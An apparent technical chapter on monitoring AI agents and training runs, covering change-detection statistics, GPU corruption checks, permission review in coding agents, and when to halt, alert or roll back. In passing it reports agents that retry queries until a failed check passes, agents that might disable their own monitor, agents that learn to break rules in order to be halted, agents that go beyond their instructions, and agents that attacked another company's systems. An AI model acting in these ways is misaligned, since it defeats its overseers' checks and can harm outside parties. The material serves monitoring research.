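*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which concerns software that follows objects in video, traces the problem to the assumption in classical tests that the number of observations is fixed in advance. A monitor violates this assumption because it stops whenever the data look bad.

A cumulative-sum chart is one remedy. It adds up small deviations over time, so a modest but lasting change eventually stands out. In the cloud-spending example, no hourly limit could both let the 70-dollar rush through and catch the slow fault, which raised spending from 20 dollars an hour to 50. Let *x* be the spending in the latest hour and update a running sum *S* every hour:

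S = max(0, previous S + x − 30)

The chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 60. The 30 is halfway between normal spending and 40 dollars an hour, the lowest faulty level that the company wants to catch. Each normal hour lowers *S* by 10, but never below zero. Under the slow fault, *S* climbs to 20, 40, 60 and then 80, so the alarm comes after four hours and 120 dollars of waste. One hour of the rush raises *S* to 40, and four normal hours bring it back to zero.

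A two-hour rush would take the sum to 80 and cause a false alarm. The chart is also slow to catch the fast fault if it updates only at the end of each hour, so the company could sensibly keep an hourly limit of 100 dollars as well.

In textbook figures for independent, normally distributed readings, an alarm on any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings and takes about 44 readings to catch a lasting shift of one standard deviation. A standard cumulative-sum chart gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings and catches the same shift in about 10. Readings from a training run are seldom independent, because each step starts from the previous step's weights, so a developer has to set the threshold using data from real runs.

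The chart limits how often false alarms occur, but it will raise one if it runs for long enough. Some operators need to limit the chance of any false alarm during a whole run. A second remedy, called an e-process, does this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and stakes it on each new observation, at odds that would be fair if nothing were wrong. If nothing is wrong, the money has no tendency to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. An operator who will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm can therefore check after every step and raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 dollars.

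Suppose a judge marks 10 per cent of the steps as suspect in runs that end well and 40 per cent in runs that end badly, independently at each step. A marked step multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and an unmarked step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Starting from 1 dollar, two marked steps bring the total to 16 dollars, an unmarked step cuts it to 10.67, and a third marked step raises it to 42.67, which is above the 20-dollar threshold and sets off the alarm. In runs that end badly, the money takes about ten steps on average to pass that threshold.

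Real judges' scores are neither independent nor so well understood. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the multipliers from past runs with known outcomes. To set the threshold, it records the highest total reached in each successful past run and chooses a value that few of those maximums exceed. Because each maximum covers the whole run, the threshold accounts for repeated checks.

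The method keeps the false-alarm rate below α unless the past runs happen to be unrepresentative, which has probability δ. With α and δ both set to 5 per cent, it needs at least 59 successful past runs. Lowering α to 1 per cent raises that minimum to 299. With too few runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity, so an operator who doesn't check the count could end up with a monitor that never raises an alarm.

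In tests on six datasets with three agents, Sadhuka and colleagues' method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than a threshold applied directly to the judge's score. Stopping failing runs early also saved money. On one dataset, the agent kept up to 90 per cent of its original accuracy while using 80 per cent of the tokens.

The 5 per cent applies to each run, so an agent that completes 1,000 successful runs a day could trigger 50 false alarms daily. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the past ones, which is reasonable to assume once the agent's training has ended. If training continues, successful runs may change, and the developer then has to collect new examples and reset the threshold.

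### AEGIS, a cheap sensor with delayed confirmation

The most detailed account of confirming suspicious results in practice comes from AEGIS, a monitor for silent data corruption. Lei and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University built it and ran it on ByteDance's language-model training for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS has a sensor that runs a quick test immediately after a calculation, and a verifier that later determines whether a suspicious result was wrong.

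One of the sensor's tests uses a shortcut for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that make up most of the work in training. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Their product is [19 22; 43 50], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The same sums can come from a second route. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two numbers gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would have added up to 42 and the two routes would have disagreed. For large matrices the second route takes far less work than the full multiplication.

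Engineers had used this kind of checksum for years, but it gave too many false alarms in language-model training because 16-bit rounding makes the two sums differ even on healthy chips. AEGIS avoids much of this problem by adding up the results inside the chip, where they still have 32-bit precision. In a test with deliberately altered values, its checksums caught 98 per cent of errors as small as the typical rounding difference. Checksums of the 16-bit results matched that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

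The sensor's other main test uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. On a healthy chip, the two versions should match in every bit, so the test needs no rounding tolerance. AEGIS keeps a short fingerprint of each version and compares them. An error early in a chain of calculations normally changes the last result too, so AEGIS compares only the last one.

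AEGIS adjusts the checksum tolerance while it runs. When a difference exceeds the current tolerance, AEGIS creates a task for the verifier and temporarily raises the tolerance, for example to double. It lowers the tolerance again after a quiet period. This prevents a burst of rounding noise from overloading the verifier, but AEGIS could miss a smaller error that soon follows a large one.

The verifier repeats the suspicious part of the calculation and compares the answer, bit by bit, with the one the sensor saved. Because it has the original answer, it can catch an error that doesn't happen again. To save memory, the sensor keeps only the inputs and outputs where the discrepancy was largest. The repeat can wait until the GPU would otherwise be idle, such as when waiting for data from another machine, and AEGIS reserves a short period at the end of each training step for any checks left over.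 If the answers differ, AEGIS reports the GPU, and the training job can go back to its last saved state and continue without that GPU.

Running every checksum slowed training by 1.6 to 2.4 per cent on average, depending on how many kinds of multiplication AEGIS covered. In production, Lei and colleagues ran the checksums on only a sample of calculations and cut the total overhead to 0.86 per cent.

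Sampling works well for faults that recur. If AEGIS checks a fraction *s* of the calculations and a fault corrupts *k* of them, the chance of sampling at least one bad result is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. At a sampling rate of 10 per cent, that chance is 10 per cent for a single error and 90 per cent for 22 errors. Sampling will usually miss a fault that happens once, but for one that recurs it mostly just delays detection. Every hardware fault that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, at intervals from seconds to days, though this may be partly because sampling is more likely to catch recurring faults.

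AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, close to the rates Meta and Google reported for their own training runs. Only three of the 18 showed up as training failures, such as a NaN loss. Comparing repeated calculations caught 12 of the incidents, and the checksums and their related warnings caught the other six.

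The warnings come from a separate test for discrepancies that never reached the verifier. At the end of each step, AEGIS compares checksum differences across GPUs that performed the same operation on different parts of the batch. It issues a warning if one GPU is far out of line, for instance a million times above the level that 90 per cent of them stay under. There were 21 such warnings beyond the confirmed reports:

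| Source of the warning | Warnings |
|---|---|
| GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce | 11 |
| One GPU that gave repeated warnings for a month but passed offline tests | 6 |
| Different GPUs in the early, unstable phase of training | 3 |
| No explanation given | 1 |

At least 52 per cent of the warnings were therefore real, or 81 per cent if the suspect GPU was faulty. That GPU passed its tests, but it could still be faulty because offline tests often miss these defects. When Lei and colleagues ran ten training jobs on each of eight machines with a history of corruption, AEGIS caught all eight, while the manufacturer's tests caught two. This comparison somewhat understates how well the manufacturer's tests work, because similar tests, run before training began, had already removed the machines they could identify.

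To look for missed faults, the researchers periodically repeated whole training tasks and investigated unexplained crashes and NaN values. They found one more faulty GPU, which had corrupted a calculation outside the main body of the model, where AEGIS had no sensor. AEGIS therefore caught 13 of the 14 known faulty GPUs. The true share could be lower, because both searches might have missed another silent fault outside the sensors' reach.

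### Coverage against overhead

AEGIS could have avoided that miss with more sensors, but overhead can rise much faster than coverage. Zheng and colleagues compared the overhead of recording results at three levels of detail during training. A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs for one operation.

| Where the program records results | Overhead | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Where machines exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% |
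| After each layer of the model | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% |

Each additional point of coverage adds about 1.9 points of overhead between the first and second levels, and nearly 13 between the second and third.

SDCHunter starts with the first level, even though that level's coverage looks very poor. It uses records at the points where machines exchange data to find a suspicious group of GPUs, and examines only that group in detail. In a test with injected errors, it found 91 per cent of the faulty GPUs, on average three training steps after the error, with an overhead of 3.9 per cent. Starting there probably works because an error tends to spread to whatever the program computes next, which is also why AEGIS chooses the last result in a chain.

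Detailed recording can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. On two defective GPUs, heavy instrumentation lowered the error rate, probably because it changed the timing of operations. It also produced NaN values that had not appeared in the original run.

Several lower-overhead checks together might catch more failures than any one of them does. Zheng and colleagues tested six checks on GPUs with confirmed defects. A monitor of loss and gradient norm caught 25 per cent of the defective GPUs, a search for unusual entries in hardware logs caught 17.5 per cent, and three kinds of offline test caught 20, 30 and 37.5 per cent. The best check, which tests whether values in the optimiser stay within calculated bounds, caught 50 per cent. All six together would catch 89 per cent if their misses were independent, but still only 50 per cent if the other five caught only GPUs that the best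 check also caught. Which total is closer to the truth can't be determined from the individual percentages, so anyone combining checks has to record which failures each one caught.

More checks also help only with the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) found that 827 checks on one agent system had prevented none of 15 audited incidents.

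### When another check is worth adding

A check is worth adding if the damage that it alone averts is greater than what it costs to run, to answer and to maintain:

N × L > C + F × h + U

*N* is the number of failures in a period that this check catches and the rest of the monitor would miss or catch too late. *L* is the average damage averted per catch. *C* is the cost of computing. *F* is the number of extra false alarms, and *h* is the cost of handling each one. *U* is the cost of upkeep, such as updating the check when the agent or its tools change.

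The second and third checks mostly catch failures that the first has already caught. In the earlier example of three independent checks, a fault occurs on 1 per cent of days and an alarm is raised whenever any check fires. Over 10,000 days, the first check catches an average of 90 faults and raises 99 false alarms. The second catches 9 more faults and raises 98 more false alarms, while the third catches 0.9 more faults and raises 97 more false alarms. Leaving aside computing and upkeep, the first check is worth having if a missed fault does more than 1.1 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio must exceed 11 for the second check and 108 for the third.

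An additional check can contribute much more if it covers a different kind of failure from the existing ones. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a check on totals caught 54 per cent of the failures in a fresh set of 120 agent runs, and adding a second check raised that to 93 per cent with no false positives. The same reasoning supports TrainCheck's selection of 100 invariants out of about 3,000, which reduced both its false positives and its overhead.

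The published figures for AEGIS are nearly complete enough to apply the rule, if we treat AEGIS as one check added to a run that already stops on crashes and NaN values. An overhead of 0.86 per cent on 35 million GPU-hours is about 301,000 GPU-hours. Ten of the 21 warnings did not lead to a confirmed fault. If each had stopped a 10,000-GPU job for an hour, which is a pessimistic guess, they would have wasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Upkeep is unknown, but if the engineers' time was equivalent to another 100,000 GPU-hours, the total is about 501,000.

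Three of the 18 incidents caused failures that people would have noticed anyway. AEGIS saved more GPU time than it used if catching the other 15 saved an average of more than 33,400 GPU-hours each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of a 10,000-GPU job.

The saving in a single bad case could be far larger than that. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defective GPU's fault shows up in only 1 per cent of replays, tracking it down by ordinary replay takes 2.9 per cent of the computing for a full training run. On a run that used 10,000 GPUs for 60 days, that would be about 418,000 GPU-hours, equal to most of the computing AEGIS used in total.

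But some silent incidents may do no harm. Ma and colleagues found that training absorbed the errors from most of their defective machines. If a harmful incident wastes ten hours of a 10,000-GPU job and a harmless one wastes nothing, AEGIS saves as much GPU time as it uses when a third of the 15 incidents are harmful. Nobody has measured what share of incidents are harmful. The estimate also leaves out the later incidents that are prevented by removing a GPU with a recurring fault.

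The value of a check can change over time. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. If the total overhead was the same in both halves, the overhead per incident rose from about 11,600 to 30,100 GPU-hours. That could justify sampling fewer calculations on a cluster that has had no incidents for some time. Switching the check off would be riskier, because 40 per cent of the defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study did not show corruption until about a year after they went into service.

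## Halting, alerting or falling back when a check fires

AEGIS's confirmed alarms name the faulty GPU, but most alarms don't point so clearly to a remedy. The spending monitor in the first example refused further purchases and paged an operator, but it could also have written a line in a log or shut the agent down. The main responses, from the mildest to the most forceful, are:

| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
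|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor records the result | Nobody may read it |
| Alert | The monitor notifies a person or program, and the agent continues | Damage continues until someone acts |
| Block one action | The harness refuses a call or withholds a result | A false alarm costs the agent a useful action |
| Repeat or roll back | The agent or training run redoes a step or returns to an earlier state | A lasting fault will recur |
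| Hand over | A simpler controller or a person takes over | The fallback usually does the job less well |
| Halt | The agent stops until something or someone restarts it | All useful work stops |

One monitor can use several of these responses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes a machine from a training run as soon as one of its GPUs disappears. For network faults, the system waits for a second alert within about five minutes, because some of those faults clear on their own.

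### When halting pays

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a halt with its cost:

halt if p × D > H

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, *D* is the damage halting would prevent if it is, and *H* is the loss caused by halting.

Suppose a halt loses 2 hours of cluster time, and ignoring a true alarm ruins 240 hours of work, the ten days for which the BLOOM drift went unnoticed. Halting then saves time on average when *p*, the probability that the alarm is true, is above 2/240, or about 0.8 per cent. Over 1,000 alarms, halting every time loses 2,000 hours. It saves 2,400 hours if 1 per cent of the alarms are real, but only 1,200 if 0.5 per cent are.

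This would justify halting on almost any alarm if the only alternative were to let the run continue, since even the monitor with 100 checks had a precision of 9 per cent. But *D* includes only the damage that a milder response would fail to prevent. If an engineer would respond to an alert by stopping the run within three hours, an automatic halt saves at most three hours of work and is worthwhile only when *p* is above 67 per cent. At night, when a response might take ten hours, the threshold is 20 per cent. The choice between an alert and a halt therefore depends heavily on how quickly, if at all, someone will respond.

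### Alerts that people stop reading

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after seeing many that didn't matter. Anthropic has published related figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93 per cent.

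Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work without telling them what it was measuring. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the request came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more others.

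If a monitor detected 90 per cent of dangerous commands and its users stopped 13.6 per cent of those, they would stop about 12 per cent of all dangerous commands. Perfect detection would raise that only to 13.6 per cent.

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect from alarm fatigue, and the test environment alone doesn't explain it.

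People seem to give more thought to larger decisions. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, though this may be partly because plans need changes more often. A monitor that requests approval for one plan also interrupts people less than one that requests approval for 50 commands.

### Blocking an action without stopping the agent

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a language model reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky or beyond what the user authorised. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed only six commands that the testers had stopped.

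The reviewing model works in two stages, much like the confirmation step described earlier. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about anything the first flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It also raised misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

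A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would still be too high if every alarm ended the session. If errors were independent, a session of 250 harmless actions would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Auto mode instead refuses only the flagged action and tells the agent why, so the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

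A long job can reach the limit of 20 refusals even when nothing is wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions will get 20 refusals on average. A limit on refusals per 100 actions would avoid this.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

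### Why a warning may not be enough

A monitor can also warn the agent itself, which interrupts nobody and leaves the decision with the agent, as in Outcome Monitors. Dip and colleagues tested whether agents act on such warnings. They asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, and made the catalogue return plausible but wrong counts, for example by ignoring a condition. SilentGuard's extra queries showed that the counts did not add up. The researchers then varied what happened after SilentGuard found the mismatch.

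| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, average of seven open models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% and 87% |
| Warning to the agent | 70.1% | 19% and 87% |
| Warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% |
| Harness accepts only counts that pass the check, but the failed count stays visible | 8.8% | 0.5% and 24.8% |
| Harness also withholds the failed count | 1.7% | 0% and 3.7% |

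The agents noticed the warnings but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers, but some models still gave them more than half the time. Without a warning, the same permission had almost no effect. Leaving the failed count visible led some agents to keep sending new queries until one happened to pass the check.

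More capable models don't reliably solve the problem. A warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4 to 11.3 per cent, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6 to 77.8 per cent. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 still gave wrong answers more than half the time after a warning. Enforcement by the harness was the only remedy that worked for every model in the study. When the harness withheld the failed count, none of the three GPT-5.6 versions gave wrong answers more than 1.4 per cent of the time.

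SilentGuard mostly achieves this by giving no answer. On faulty tasks, correct answers from the seven open models fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks are faulty, an unguarded agent gives about 68 correct answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 tasks. With SilentGuard, it gives about 65 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and says it can't determine the other 33.

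Blocking is more useful when the agent can correct the mistake. In another test, agents queried nine public research databases using documentation that misnamed one filter. Unguarded agents answered incorrectly 89.8 per cent of the time. SilentGuard checks each request before it runs and rejects any containing a filter that the database doesn't list. As with the airline gates, the agent could then try again. Wrong answers fell to 21.3 per cent, and correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent.

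Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair the count by calculating it another way. They ran 216 tasks, without a language model, on six kinds of fault that they had devised after finishing the design. Automatic repair gave 79 correct answers, compared with 41 from SilentGuard, but it also gave 102 wrong answers, compared with 53. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user would have had more reason to trust those answers than an unguarded agent's. SilentGuard's 53 wrong answers all came from faults that its checks couldn't detect, so withholding results when a check fires couldn't have prevented them.

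### Rolling back an agent

Rolling back returns an agent to a point before the mistake and lets it try again. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested this on 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer. The harness restored each conversation to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there with one of several instructions.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
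|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The details of the error, often with the right total | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |

All five versions used a rollback, so the difference between 16 and 45 per cent measures the value of telling the agent which check had failed. Giving the agent the right answer worked no better than naming the check, which suggests that the agent's own re-examination produced the improvement. Of the four instructions, only naming the failed check was clearly better than a plain second attempt after correction for multiple comparisons.

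Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised success from 52 to 73 per cent. It broke no runs that were already correct, because the checks had flagged none of them. A monitor with more false alarms would also have rolled back good runs and might have spoiled some.

Retrying works poorly when the fault lies in a tool, since the tool is likely to return the same bad result. In a separate set of 25 live runs with five kinds of injected fault, retries fixed four of the five cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and none of the others. When an agent was stuck in a loop, the useful response was to end the run, which happened after 10 steps with the monitor and 30 without it.

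Dip and colleagues found the same division between one-time and permanent faults on ToolMaze. Sending every call twice and keeping the second result raised task success to 60.4 per cent when a fault occurred only once, compared with 47.6 per cent for SilentGuard. Repeating the calls made no difference in the catalogue tests, where the faults were permanent.

Sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 times for SilentGuard. A harness can't undo a sent email by restoring the agent's conversation, so before it repeats any action with an outside effect, it has to find out whether the first attempt went through, as the refund example showed.

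### Repeating a training step

Repeating a step is safer in training, because the old weights are still available and nothing has happened outside the computer. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested this remedy by flipping bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained small language models. Their monitor raises an alarm when the size of the weight update changes abruptly:

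|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√ΔG)

Rₜ is the typical size of the update at step *t*, taken from the group of weights that changes most. μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With α at 0.05, the alarm requires a change in R of more than 20 times μ if the gradient norm rises by 1, but a change of twice μ is enough if the norm rises by 100.

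After an alarm, the program repeats the step with the same data and weights. This tests the alarm, as in Google's training of Gemini, and also repairs the damage. If an unusual batch of data caused the jump, the jump would recur, and training could continue.

The researchers injected a fault about once every 100 steps, and each lasted from one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, had a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.26 in a run without faults. The faults had set the models back by roughly 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With repetition, the loss returned to 3.26. The two smaller models also recovered fully, and monitoring slowed training by about 1 per cent or less.

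Each fault erased an average of 30 to 40 steps of progress, and repeating a step uses only one, so repeating is worthwhile when more than about 3 per cent of alarms are true. At Google, 6 per cent of alarms revealed real corruption, so repeating the step would be worthwhile there too if those faults did similar damage.

These results are probably a best case. Altenbernd and colleagues switched off the faults during each repeat, but a defective GPU might corrupt the repeat too. They also used a single GPU and injected faults far more often than faults occur in practice. If a GPU keeps triggering repeats, the better response is to replace it.

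### When stopping does harm

The responses described so far work only if pausing is safe. When it isn't, as with the robot helicopter, the monitor needs a fallback. The fallback must be ready before anything goes wrong, take over while recovery is still possible, and be unaffected by the fault that triggered it.

The first flight of Ariane 5, a European Space Agency (ESA) rocket, failed on the last of these points. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. It had two, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software.

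The software in each unit tried to convert a number to an integer, and the conversion failed with an error. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed the values would stay within safe limits. On Ariane 5's trajectory, one of the three values exceeded those limits.

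The rocket could have survived the error. The specification required a unit to respond to any software error by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. Both units failed almost simultaneously, and a restart was not feasible because a unit can't easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight. The inquiry board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

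The rule made sense for a random hardware fault, since the standby unit would probably still work. But a design error affects every copy of the same software, as Schneider's fail-stop processors had already illustrated. The check had also detected a real error, but in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. The calculation came from Ariane 4, where it helped crews restart a countdown after a short delay.

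The decision rule gives the same answer. A halt in flight was likely to destroy the rocket, and the error itself could do no worse. *H* was therefore at least as large as *D*, so no value of *p* could justify halting. According to the board, the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* says that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending best-effort data, and it also recommends confining errors to the task in which they occur and providing backups. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) include "no processor shutdown" when the unit detects a fault.

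Continuing with a best estimate is also risky, because the estimate may be badly wrong. It is the better choice only when stopping is certain to do great harm, or when the rest of the system can detect that the data have become less reliable.

A monitor should halt an irreversible action on weaker evidence than a reversible one. Suppose a shop's monitor can hold a payment for review at a cost of 2 dollars in staff time. If the payment is a 5,000-dollar bank transfer that the shop can't recover, holding it is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.04 per cent. If the payment is store credit that the shop can cancel, and correcting a mistake costs 5 dollars, the threshold is 40 per cent, so the monitor should let most store credit through.

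### What a halt costs

A training run can stop safely because it can later resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's values. After a failure, though, the GPUs do no useful work until the operators have found the fault, replaced any bad machines, loaded a checkpoint and redone the work since it was saved. Wan and colleagues report that the steps after finding the fault often take more than 10 minutes on 10,000 GPUs, or over 1,600 GPU-hours.

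Finding the fault can take much longer. In two of ByteDance's production training runs, each on 9,600 GPUs, Wan and colleagues measured an average of 10 seconds to resolve a GPU memory error, which points directly to a machine. NaN values, which can come from hardware, data or code, took 71 minutes on average and two hours at most. The 2 hours used for *H* in the decision rule matches their worst case and amounts to 19,200 GPU-hours on 9,600 GPUs.

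ByteDance reduces these costs by trying simple remedies first. In 19 large training jobs, removing a suspect machine resolved 32.5 per cent of failures, restarting without changes resolved 22.7 per cent, and returning to an earlier version of the code resolved 9.2 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent required a replay to locate the faulty machine.

That replay runs twice, with the machines grouped differently each time. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first replay groups consecutive machines in fours, and the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The second groups machines by their remainder after division by six, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This method works when a single machine is at fault and the fault recurs in both replays.

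When a job hangs, ByteDance's system may replace a whole group of eight machines although only one or two are faulty. The six or seven healthy machines it removes are about half a per cent of the 1,200 machines in a 9,600-GPU job, and spare machines are ready to take over. Waiting for an exact diagnosis would leave the entire cluster idle.

The amount of work lost in a halt also depends on how often the program saves checkpoints. A standard approximation for the best interval, known as Young's formula, is

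T = √(2 × C × M)

where *C* is the time that training stops to save a checkpoint and *M* is the average time between failures. Wan and colleagues measured a *C* of about 13 seconds for an ordinary method on 16,384 GPUs, and they cite Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on a cluster of similar size. With those values, the program should save every 510 seconds, or eight and a half minutes. Saving then takes about 2.5 per cent of the time, and redoing lost work takes about another 2.5 per cent.

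False halts add to this overhead if they also force a return to the last checkpoint. One false halt for every real failure would halve *M*. The best checkpoint interval would fall to six minutes, and the combined overhead would rise from 5.1 to 7.2 per cent, not counting diagnosis and restarting. ByteDance's own method, which copies checkpoints to the memory of other machines while training continues, pauses training for only about 0.02 seconds and can save after every step with less than 1 per cent overhead.

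Young's formula assumes that people notice a failure immediately. After a silent failure, the newest checkpoints may contain the fault, and loading one would bring it back. An operator therefore also needs checkpoints going back at least as far as the longest plausible detection delay. For BLOOM, that would have meant more than ten days.

Halts last longest when people have to decide whether it is safe to continue. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems. In September, after further incidents, it imposed a broader pause on training and other work with its most capable models. Two weeks is 336 hours, more than the 240 hours of work at stake in the earlier example, so a halt of that length makes sense only if *D* includes harm outside the training run.

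### If the monitor itself breaks

A monitor can crash, lose its data feed or stop responding. A separate program can detect this by watching for Gray's "I am alive" messages and can raise an alert when one is missing. Someone then has to decide whether the agent may continue without the monitor.

The decision rule still applies, but without an alarm *p* is only the ordinary chance that a fault starts during the outage. If faults start on 1 per cent of days and the monitor will be back in an hour, that chance is about 0.04 per cent. If the restored monitor can detect the fault, the run loses at most about an hour of training, so it makes no sense to stop the run and lose 2 hours. The operators should continue, keep the last checkpoint that the working monitor approved, and check the missed period afterwards.

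If the monitor can't check the missed period later, a fault would again ruin 240 hours of work. Once the run has gone 20 hours without the monitor, the expected loss would reach 2 hours of work, so a repair that will take several days would justify a halt.

An agent that acts in the world needs a stricter rule, because a later check can't undo an irreversible action. If the refund gate crashes, the shop's agent can still look up orders and answer questions, but the harness should hold refunds until the gate works again. Reddy and colleagues let calls through, which is reasonable in a benchmark, where a wrong cancellation harms nobody. Stopping may be the most dangerous option for a moving vehicle, so a simpler controller should take over.

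The ordinary fault rate is the wrong estimate if the agent could have caused the monitor's outage. An agent that can edit files on the machine where its monitor runs might disable the monitor, deliberately or by accident. An outage is then a sign that something may be wrong, and the harness should at least block risky actions until someone has found the cause.

Monitoring can also damage a working system. Wan and colleagues traced one training slowdown to a diagnostic tool that had removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed, so they ran too slowly. The remedy was to correct the tool's side effect, and halting the run would only have delayed training further.

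## How halts change what the agent learns

Halts waste machine time and leave work unfinished. A halt during training also affects what the agent learns, because being stopped is part of the experience it learns from.

### The value of a halt

Let *r* be the agent's reward per step, *g* the discount factor that shrinks a reward for each step of delay, and *d* the probability that the monitor halts the agent after any given step. If a halt ends all reward, the value *V* of carrying on is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next step, if there is one:

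V = r + g(1 − d)V

Solving for *V* gives

V = r / (1 − g(1 − d))

With *g* at 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, an agent that never halts has a value of 100. If the probability of a halt rises to 5 per cent per step, the value falls to 16.8. Training therefore steers the agent away from whatever leads to halts, even when this means much less reward per step. For example, a safe task with a reward of 0.2 per step has a value of 20, so the agent will prefer it to a task with five times the reward and a 5 per cent risk of a halt at each step.

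The effect reverses when rewards are negative. Designers often subtract a point per step to make an agent finish sooner. At −1 per step, the value is −100 without halts and −16.8 with them, so the agent does better by getting itself halted. Suppose a delivery takes the warehouse robot 30 steps. It loses 26 points over those steps, after discounting, but only 1 point if it breaks a rule on the first step and is halted. Unless the delivery earns a bonus of more than about 33 points, training will favour breaking the rule.

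In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. With halts it can, since adding 2 points per step would turn the second case into the first. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that a constant added to the reward acts as a bonus proportional to the agent's chance of surviving.

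The reward on the final step also matters, and it differs between common test environments. In the experiments in *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated runner called HalfCheetah loses a point on the step that ends an episode, a robot dog gets zero, and a four-legged robot called Ant still gets its usual bonus for staying healthy. Moving a monitor from one environment to another may therefore change what the agent learns from a halt, even if the monitor itself stays the same.

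### Termination or interruption

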